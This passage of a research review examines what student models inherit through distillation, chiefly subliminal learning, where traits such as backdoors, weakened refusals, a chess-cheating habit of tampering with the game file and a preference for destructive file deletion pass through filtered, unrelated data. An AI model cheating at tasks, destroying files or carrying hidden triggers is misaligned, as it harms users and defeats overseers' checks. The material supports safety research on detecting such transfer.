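R1's treatment of Chinese politics is a better test because few Western models share it. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and that three American models treat as harmless. R1 answers 97.3% of them with a stock statement of the Chinese government's position and openly refuses the rest. In both cases it skips its usual reasoning and leaves that part of the reply empty.

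Naseh and colleagues also examined whether the censorship persisted in the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Their prompts make it hard to measure how much of the censorship the students inherited, because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored. R1's own censorship rate is therefore 100% by construction, and any student is likely to look less censored than R1.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports on an R1 model with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek released only one R1 model of that size, the student it built from Llama. That model refused to discuss the Chinese political system and censorship, while a Llama model in the same comparison discussed both. In 96% of the refusals that the researchers examined, its reasoning stopped as soon as it began. At least some of the censorship therefore seems to have survived distillation.

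R1 also produces empty chains of reasoning. Because this habit is unusual, sharing it is stronger evidence of inheritance than a shared refusal would be. *Stemma* uses shared wrong answers in a similar way to trace a model's ancestry. The habit seems to accompany the refusals without causing them, since the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning.

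The simplest explanation is that some of R1's 800,000 samples were censored answers of this kind. DeepSeek did not publish the samples, so outsiders can't check. If one sample in a thousand was censored, the students would have seen 800 examples. In experiments on poisoned training data, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data, and the same may be true here.

### Teaching refusals on purpose

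Developers who want a student to refuse can give it refusals to learn from. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced, this works as follows:

1. A strong reasoning model receives a request, harmful or harmless, along with the safety policy that applies to it. It reasons about the policy and then answers or refuses.
2. Another model scores the results, and the developer discards the unsafe ones.
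3. The student trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, without the policy.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested all 42 pairings of seven teachers and six students. Most of the teachers were themselves distilled from R1. A safety gap between teacher and student remained, even after a further round of reinforcement learning. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. Some did badly even with a student built from the same base model.

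Small teachers did pass on their lack of skill. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after training on reasoning generated by the smallest model distilled from R1.

Pathmanathan and Huang traced the remaining unsafe answers to the students' own base models. When they asked a student the same harmful question eight times, it often answered safely more than half the time, even if its first answer was unsafe. The unsafe answers were closer to what the base model would have written. Choosing the answer least like the base model's, as measured by the two models' internal activity, cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. The link to the base model is a correlation, but it is consistent with the student having learned a new way to respond without losing the old one.

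Results for Qwen3-8B suggest that a company can distill a student with reasonably good safeguards from its own model. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B without reinforcement learning, by distillation from a much larger Qwen3 model, partly on text the student itself generated. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, it refused more readily than the R1 students.

### Why skills travel better than limits

Training on a teacher's text moves the student only towards what that text contains. Suppose two teachers write identical answers to harmless questions, but one refuses to help with a cyberattack and the other agrees. If the dataset contains only harmless questions, both teachers produce the same dataset, and training on it produces the same student. How that student responds to a request for help with an attack depends on its base model and on how far training on helpful answers has moved it towards answering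 everything.

A skill is different because the examples, such as solved problems and working programs, show it directly.

The way people collect data widens the gap. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted programming and long tasks with tools, where a teacher model rarely has reason to refuse. When it does, the refusal is useless as a solution, so a sensible distiller discards it. Tang and Yen's procedure, which kept only correct answers, would have removed every refusal.

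This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's claim that distilled models keep strong coding ability and learn little of the original's safety training. But the claim is too broad for students whose base models already refuse harmful requests. Budathoki and colleagues' Llama student did not comply with about 60% of HarmBench requests, even after distillation in the chat format.

The example of the two teachers assumes that they answer harmless questions identically, but real teachers do not. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B that differed in how they weigh human safety against getting a job done, and had both answer the same science questions. In a test where the model must choose between completing its task and avoiding a stated risk to people, Qwen2.5-7B students of the cautious teacher avoided the harm in 58.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% for students of the reckless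 one. The two sets of students showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Their teachers had complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rates, so there was little difference in refusals for the students to learn.

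## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

Training on a teacher model's answers to science questions made Tang and Yen's student models more cautious or more reckless. A careful reader might find hints of the teacher's attitude in those answers. In subliminal learning, however, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that shows no visible trace of it, such as lists of numbers. If this happened in commercial distillation, the students of a faulty model could still have its fault after the owner shut it down, even though inspectors had found nothing wrong with the training data.

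### How the experiment works

Alex Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reused the procedure with few changes:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by adding an instruction to its system prompt (text that comes before the conversation). The instruction might be that the model loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
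2. The teacher does a task that has nothing to do with the trait. Usually it receives a few numbers and adds up to ten more.
3. A filter discards answers that mention the trait or break the required format. For number lists, only digits and separators remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher, without the trait.
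5. They fine-tune a control student in the same way, on answers from the model without the trait.
6. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is, and compare the replies.

For each trait, van der Weijden and colleagues collected 30,000 answers, kept 10,000 after filtering, and trained five students that differed only in their random seed.

According to the follow-up papers, Cloud and colleagues found the effect for animal preferences and broadly harmful behaviour, and with numbers, computer code and written-out reasoning. It did not appear when teacher and student had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer also eliminated it.

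A teacher can pass on a trait without writing the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which researchers use a teacher with the trait to score existing examples, then train the student on those that fit it best.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out a weakness in asking models about their favourite animals. A student that answers "owl" may have acquired the teacher's preference, or it may be more likely to mention owls whatever the question. The difference hardly matters for owls, but it matters for a trait like deception, because a model can mention deception often without being deceptive.

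### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect transfer between models that start from the same weights.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. Giving the teacher its trait moves its weights to θ₀ + D, where D is the change in each weight. For some unrelated prompt, let J be the sensitivity of the model's output to each weight, measured at θ₀. If D is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's initial output by about JD.

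The student trains to close this gap, so its loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs:

loss = ½ |f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)|²

At the start, the gradient of this loss is −J'JD, where J' is the transpose of J (J with its rows and columns swapped). One step of training with step size h moves the student's weights by

hJ'JD

The dot product of this movement with D is positive if the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction:

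D · hJ'JD = h (JD) · (JD) = h|JD|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student moves partly towards the teacher, unless the trait has no effect on these outputs. In that case, JD is zero and the student stays where it is. The argument holds even when the prompt is unrelated to the trait.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first controls how much it likes owls, and the second controls how readily it refuses harmful requests. Its output on number prompts rises equally with either weight, so J = (1, 1). The researchers' training changes the teacher by D = (3, −1), which makes it fonder of owls and less likely to refuse. The teacher's output changes by JD = 3 − 1 = 2. With h = 0.5, the student moves by 0.5 × 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1).

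The dot product with D is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, as guaranteed. But the student has gained only a third of the teacher's fondness for owls, and it has become more likely to refuse, while the teacher became less likely to. The guarantee applies only to the overall direction of the change, so a single trait can still move the opposite way.

The student also stops there, because its output has risen by 2, the same as the teacher's, so the loss is zero. The output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it does not determine how the teacher changed each one. More varied prompts would help. For example, if the model had a second output with sensitivities (1, −1), the same step would move the student by (3, −1), the same change the teacher made.

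The guarantee does not apply to a student with a different base model, because it starts from different weights and has different sensitivities. However, Tang and colleagues found that transfer is still possible.

The derivation covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits using only the ten digit outputs, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

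The student was never trained on images of digits, yet it recognised 55.3% of digits on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. On average, each training step pushed it only slightly towards recognising digits. The cosine between the direction of training and the direction that would improve digit recognition averaged 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10.1% of digits. In this network, a slight push repeated over many steps caused the transfer.

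In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested ordinary networks for comparison with quantum ones and found that transfer depended heavily on how much the change in the teacher affected the outputs the student learned from. They trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student was trained to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a very small network, it confused trousers and sandals 41% as often as the teacher did. Wider networks transferred less, and convolutional networks, a type designed for images, transferred almost nothing. In those networks, the change that caused the confusion barely affected the outputs for digits, so JD was close to zero. In a separate test with random noise, transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved very far from the shared start, where the approximation behind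 the derivation breaks down.

### Repeating the animal experiments

van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's fine-tuning for it was no longer available. They used three open-weight models instead. Transfer was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral. They also tried new traits (a fondness for particular actors or politicians) and a new task, continuing a list of chess moves. Transfer was stronger for politicians than for animals, and weaker with chess moves than with numbers.

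In one of the largest effects, the Qwen control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of replies, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. But Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, which the derivation allows.

The trait was hard to detect in the training data. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's, where 0.5 is guessing. Transfer became stronger when the lists were restricted to single digits, although this should have left less room for a hidden signal. The change in the students was easier to see than the signal in the data. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked the Qwen students for a favourite animal, about half the replies were no longer a clean one-word answer, compared with about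 1% for the controls.

Results also vary widely between runs. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen students of a whale-loving teacher named whales 48.1% of the time on average, up from 0.6% before training, with a standard deviation between runs of 29.7 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the owl preference rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, while the other four animals stayed below 1%. Weak transfer may not be true of all Gemma models, because the larger Gemma-3-12B showed more owl transfer than Qwen in a further test, although those students trained only on the most telling number lists.

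Liu and colleagues explain the variation with an extended version of the derivation. Each training step adds a push towards the trait, which is positive on average, and a remainder from everything else the student learns from the data. The trait appears only if the accumulated push outweighs the remainder. They also tried to prevent transfer by penalising movement along the trait's direction during training. When the teacher was instructed to be malicious, this cut the share of harmful replies from Qwen students from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. However, a developer can only do this for a trait it already suspects.

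A student may also gain a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much the student's probability of each possible answer rose. In one case, the student's probability of "green" rose more than that of "emerald", its teacher's favourite. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases, and in 508 of these it was a similar one, such as another shade of the same colour. A tester who checked a student only for the exact fault found in its teacher could therefore miss a related one.

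### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line instruction is enough to make a model say it loves owls, so a student that acquires this preference has learned something very simple. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested in *Beyond Owls* whether more complex traits can also pass through unrelated data. In each experiment, the teacher and student started from the same Qwen model.

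| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison | Student trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a straight-line formula | Probabilities |
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training | Text |
| Replying in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name | Probabilities |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training | Probabilities |

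The researchers built a tiny neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The network was new, so no language model could have already learned its behaviour. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers removed anything containing digits or words related to the task, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position.

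R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a model's predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always giving the average. The student scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best straight-line formula, so it had learned something about a function that never appeared in its training data. This student's result was the strongest of three attempts with different random networks. The other two students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the straight-line formulas for their networks.

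The student scored 0.00 when it was trained on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. All its answers still had the right format of four whole numbers, up from 0.1% before training.

The base model counted letters in a list of words correctly only 27.3% of the time. The researchers trained a teacher to do it well, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed answers that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the text of the remaining answers reached 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8% when the researchers restricted the adapters of both teacher and student to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. No instruction they tried raised the base model above 29.8%.

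In the French backdoor experiment, the teacher replied in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. It then wrote number lists, and the researchers kept the half that were most characteristic of it, about 90,000. The three students trained on these lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name, with a range of 15.0% to 38.8% across students. They never did so for prompts with a male name or no name. For female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training, the rate was 20.2%.

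A student also acquired this backdoor from text alone, but that took 4.5 million number lists. It first replied in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French replies peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

**Cheating at chess.** In this test, a model plays a chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the position. The researchers made the teacher cheat by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. The steered teacher cheated in nearly every game and won 90.6% of its games.

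The three students were trained on 100,000 number lists from the steered teacher, and each played 64 games. They tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games, and won 43.2% of all games. Controls trained on lists from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games. So neither the number lists themselves nor steering in general explains the increase.

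Three of the four main results depend on the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get. Several of the experiments also restricted adapters to the attention layers, which is unusual in practice. With adapters of the same rank on all layers, the French backdoor hardly transferred. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as a measure of how often it does.

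The risk is greatest for people who train a student from the teacher's own base model. DeepSeek's R1 students started from Llama and Qwen models, so they are not in this group. A company might be, however, if it withdrew a fine-tune for cheating and trained a replacement from the same base on the fine-tune's saved outputs. The replacement might still cheat even if the company filtered every mention of cheating out of those outputs.

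### Deleting files

Companies often train AI agents on records of another model using tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a dangerous habit can pass through such records. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The fine-tuned model then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest.

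The students received 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which they could either destroy something or take a reversible step such as archiving it. They chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Some of this increase came from the teacher's short plans, not its preference for deletion. Its plans usually had a single action, while the original model's had three or four. The students learned to act at once, and sometimes the action was destructive. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one. Its students still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

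In a more realistic test, the agents could look up information first and their actions took effect:

| Model | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher with reversible tools | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

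The controls stayed close to the original model on the first measure, so most of the remaining increase comes from the teacher's habit. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, destroying protected items in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every configuration.

Results differed greatly between training runs. In the test with ambiguous tasks, the three students of the deleting teacher scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dang and colleagues also had another language model check the filtered plans. It flagged one plan out of 1,200, and students trained without that plan were no safer on average. The student that had scored 8.8% scored 27.8% when trained without it, which mainly shows how unstable a single result is.

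The filter may have passed information to the students. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the deleting teacher's students trained on a different selection of tasks. Reading the surviving plans would not reveal this signal, because it would lie in which plans were missing. This cannot be the whole explanation, since with larger models the filter kept most of the plans and the students still picked up the habit. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted it.

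They also trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not acquire that rule. The teacher had learned the rule poorly, which may explain why the result differs from that of the French backdoor. Depending on the run, it chose a destructive action in 18% to 64% of trials with the phrase, while the French teachers followed their rule 95.5% of the time.

### How badly compromised the teacher has to be

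An owner who shuts down a model may have found that its safeguards fail only some of the time. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a student model inherits from a teacher with partly weakened safeguards. The researchers found the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and steered the teacher away from it by different amounts. They trained a student on each steered version's answers to the same harmless prompts, then sent both models 100 harmful requests and counted how many each complied with.

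| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues divide the student's increase over its control by the teacher's increase over the unsteered model. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, so the student's increase was about three fifths of the teacher's. Llama students inherited almost none of the increase until the teacher complied with nearly every request, and then they inherited about a quarter to a third of it. Qwen students inherited a substantial share even from moderately weakened teachers.

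The control students show that harmless fine-tuning alone accounted for only one or two points of the increase. Losing its refusals changed the Qwen teacher's harmless answers enough to affect its student, so these models differ from the earlier example of two teachers with identical harmless answers.

The researchers did not steer teachers in random directions as a control, so part of the effect may come from disturbing a teacher in any way. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were too garbled to use as normal text. Still, a teacher that complied with about half of harmful requests produced a nearly safe Llama student and a Qwen student that complied with a quarter of them, so an owner would have to test the students themselves.

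### Steering vectors as an explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns that vector. They measured the average change the instruction caused in the teacher's activations and found that training moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction. In a control student, the similarity between the two directions stayed at about 0.1.

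They then tested whether the vector causes the transfer:

- Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour the teacher's animal without any training.
- Undoing the change along that vector in the student removed more than half of the effect.
- When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its number lists, with the instruction still in place, the lists passed on almost none of the preference.

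The vector also helps predict which animal preferences transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire preferences for those on which steering worked well (a correlation of 0.75). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not acquire a preference for any of them.

On this account, a vector that turns a model's attention to cats also slightly changes which numbers it generates, in a way that depends on that model's weights. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the change in the numbers. Training a student with the same weights to reproduce those numbers pushes its activations along the same vector, so it also acquires the preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* offers a similar explanation, in which the teacher acts almost like a random network while it generates numbers. This would explain why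 shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, since only their exact pattern can transmit the trait.

Blank and colleagues found that students acquired preferences only when the researchers trained adapters instead of all the weights and used an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. If this holds generally, a developer could avoid much of the problem by retraining all of a student's weights. But Cloud and colleagues reported transfer in small networks with plain gradient descent, and another group has reported it in language models, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the language-model result.

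Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector does not fully reproduce Qwen's preference for cats, and that removing the vector does not fully eliminate the preference. In a harder test of the single-vector explanation, Dubiński and colleagues used the correct answers to two tasks, the random network and letter counting, to train the best single vector they could find for each.

| Test | Best single vector | Student |
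|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs (R²) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, inputs halfway between whole numbers (R²) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random network, inputs written as words (R²) | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, totals of 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, totals of 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector matched the student on the random network's ordinary inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones, so the student had learned something broader. Several vectors, or vectors at several layers, might do better. Still, one vector can produce some complex behaviour. A single steering vector made the chess teacher cheat, and a single steering vector also produced the French backdoor in the teacher whose 4.5 million lists passed it on from text alone.

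### Implanted traits and natural ones

The researchers deliberately gave the teachers all these traits. Dubiński and colleagues say they chose skills, backdoors and cheating at chess as stand-ins for more worrying traits, such as scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative) or secret loyalty to a person or government, because those traits are hard to bring out and measure reliably. Nobody has shown scheming, or a goal that a model developed during ordinary training, passing to a student through unrelated data.

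It is hard to predict whether such a trait would pass more or less easily than an implanted one. The derivation applies to both implanted and natural traits, because D includes every change to the teacher's weights since the shared start. But it does not determine how much of each change the student will pick up. The implanted traits were strong, and most teachers showed them nearly every time. A scheming model would rarely show its goal, and the Llama-2 results suggest that some students inherit little from a teacher with a mild fault.

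Commercial training datasets are larger and more varied than these number lists, and may contain material related to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues think this could strengthen transfer, though they did not test it. The two-weight example also suggests this, because a wider range of outputs revealed more of the teacher's change.

A company could test whether a fault that a model developed on its own, such as a habit of cheating on coding tasks, passes to another model through unrelated data. It would have the faulty model write the data, train a student model on that data from the same starting weights, and compare the student with a control. Outsiders could run the same test on open-weight models if the developer has published both the starting weights and the finished model.

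## Experiments on traits passed between different base models

A competitor that distils a closed model seldom has that model's base weights. If DeepSeek or Alibaba trains a student on Claude's answers, the student starts as one of the company's own models or an open one, so experiments in which teacher and student share a base model do not cover this case. Most early tests between different base models found no hidden transfer of traits. Two studies from late 2026 found some, but it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model.

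### What changes when the starting weights differ

The shared-start guarantee, that a student's first step goes at least partly in its teacher's direction, depends on using one set of sensitivities, J, twice: once to turn the teacher's trait D into a change of output, and once to turn that change back into a step for the student. A student with another base has its own sensitivities, K. Its first step differs from a control student's by

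hK'JD

and the dot product of this difference with D is h(KD) · (JD). KD and JD are now different vectors, so the result can be negative. If the models differ in size, their weights do not correspond at all and the dot product has no meaning.

In the earlier two-weight model, the first weight controls fondness for owls and the second controls refusals. The teacher's trait is D = (3, −1), which raises its output on number prompts by 2. If the student is a different model with K = (−1, 1), its output on those prompts falls as its fondness for owls rises. With h = 0.5, the student's weights change by 0.5 × 2 × (−1, 1) = (−1, 1), so it becomes less fond of owls.

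The algebra does not rule out transfer either. If K happened to resemble J, the student would move much as before. Two models that learned from similar text might link certain numbers with certain animals in similar ways, so it takes an experiment to find out whether traits transfer.

Blank and colleagues tested how far different models share such links. For ten traits, they extracted one steering vector from Qwen2.5-7B and another from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B. They checked whether steering each model with its own vector helped it predict the numbers that the other had written under the same trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They also tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length, and steering helped each version predict the other's numbers. If the original is itself a fine-tune of an open-weight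 model, a competitor could start from the same base, and the stronger same-base results would apply to its student.

### Tests that found no transfer

Blank and colleagues also ran the whole animal experiment between Qwen and OLMo. Each model's students trained on number lists that the other model had written while instructed to love an animal. The table gives the share of 5,000 answers that named the animal:

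| Animal | Qwen before training | Qwen student of OLMo | OLMo before training | OLMo student of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Only one of the six comparisons showed a gain of more than a fraction of a point. The OLMo student of a Qwen teacher that preferred dogs gained 1.3 points, which is at the edge of what sampling error could produce, and one such result in six is not surprising. When Qwen taught a copy of itself, 67.7% of the student's answers named cats.

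Four of the six rates fell, some by half or more. Training on numbers may make a model less likely to name these animals whatever the teacher prefers, and such a drop could hide a small transferred preference. The students are compared only with the untrained models, so separating the two effects would require a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model that favored cats. The preference did not transfer, even though the models belong to the same product line. The rates at which the trained models named cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

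Dubiński and colleagues tested the transfer of a skill instead of a preference. Their Qwen teacher, trained to count letters, had greatly improved a Qwen student's counting through answers to unrelated instructions. When they trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on a set of such answers, it counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for Nemotron before training. Nemotron could learn the task, since training it directly on counting questions raised its score to 80.9%.

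### Thousands of students, mostly small gains

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues published a much larger search. They used small models trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. Most came from Pythia, a family built for research on training, and the rest were OLMo models with one billion parameters. With these families they could vary one factor at a time: the random initial weights, the order in which a model read its pretraining text, the text itself, the model's size or its architecture.

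Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights had the same ones, so they had to train two new models.

The researchers taught each teacher a preference with 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the students trained on 10,000 of these after filtering. The researchers measured a student's preference by the probability it gave to the animal's name at the end of 50 new sentences. They repeated this with many training settings for teachers and students.

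Most students of a different model gained no noticeable trait, so an average over all of them could have hidden the few that did. The researchers therefore counted "exceedances", meaning students of a biased teacher that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. To estimate how many would occur by chance, they shuffled the labels "biased" and "control" 20,000 times and recounted after each shuffle. For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, they found 5,010 exceedances, while 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 586. In every condition they tested, the count was well above the level expected by chance.

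| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
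| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The gains are in percentage points over a matched control. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat all the controls, so when both ingredients differed, the typical Pythia student gained less than 0.8 points. That is still not trivial for these models, which initially gave each animal a probability of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%. The median of 2.5 points across architectures covers different students, measured against different controls, and a smaller share of them beat all the controls, so it does not mean that more distant models pass on more.

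The large gains in the last column are rare, and some come from students too damaged for a company to keep. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often appeared after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The OLMo results don't have this weakness, because the same procedure barely affected OLMo's language ability. The difference between same-model and cross-model transfer was also smaller in OLMo, with a median of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when initial weights and text both differed.

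Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can pass on part of a biased teacher's preference. They took the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's lists and built new lists by drawing each number independently at those frequencies. These lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference to students of the same model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Frequencies are a simpler signal than the exact order of the numbers, and another model trained on similar text might respond to them in a similar way. The experiment used students of the teacher's own model, so this is only a possible explanation for transfer between models.

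### Training on a different model's probabilities

Transfer between models was far more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to prefer bears, using thousands of invented documents that mention in passing how beloved bears are. The students then learned by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scored text the students wrote. Control students learned from a teacher trained on similar documents that mentioned no animals.

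The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The pairs included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a Pythia model paired with a version of OLMo trained by the chipmaker AMD, and Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

Most of that signal may not have been hidden. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places where the text never mentions one. Filtering out sentences about bears doesn't change those probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested this with a variant that keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. When they removed the names of ten animals from the calculation, the preference still passed weakly between copies of one model, but it almost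 disappeared between the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter Pythia models.

The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. Tests on versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining showed that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop at different times. So if one model learns little from a second, the second may still learn a lot from the first. Likewise, a company can't conclude that its model resists hidden traits just because the model learned little from a biased copy of itself.

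### A Llama student of a Qwen teacher

In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested two chat models from different companies. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write one million lists of numbers, then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B students on those lists with the same settings. Before fine-tuning, Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers. Afterwards it named them in a few percent, while the Qwen students did so in 57% to 80%.

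Feng and colleagues trained one student per setting on the full million lists. They found the same gap when they trained two students for each model on 200,000 of the lists. The figure for Llama is a change from the untrained model, so it would include any effect of training on numbers itself. However, such training seems to have lowered the rate in most of Blank and colleagues' tests, so it probably did not cause the rise.

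### Why the results disagree

Several differences between the experiments can account for the mix of failures and successes, and the amount of data is probably the most important. Blank and colleagues' standard dataset had 10,000 number lists, a hundredth of what Feng and colleagues gave the Llama student. Feng and colleagues found that the amount matters even within one model. With 10,000 lists, only students with the smallest adapters acquired the preference for cats, but with 500,000, every student did, including one whose weights the researchers retrained in full. Repeating the same 10,000 lists forty times was a poor substitute for new ones.

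(This also weakens Blank and colleagues' suggestion that retraining all of a student's weights prevents subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues likewise saw a preference pass under full retraining with plain gradient descent.)

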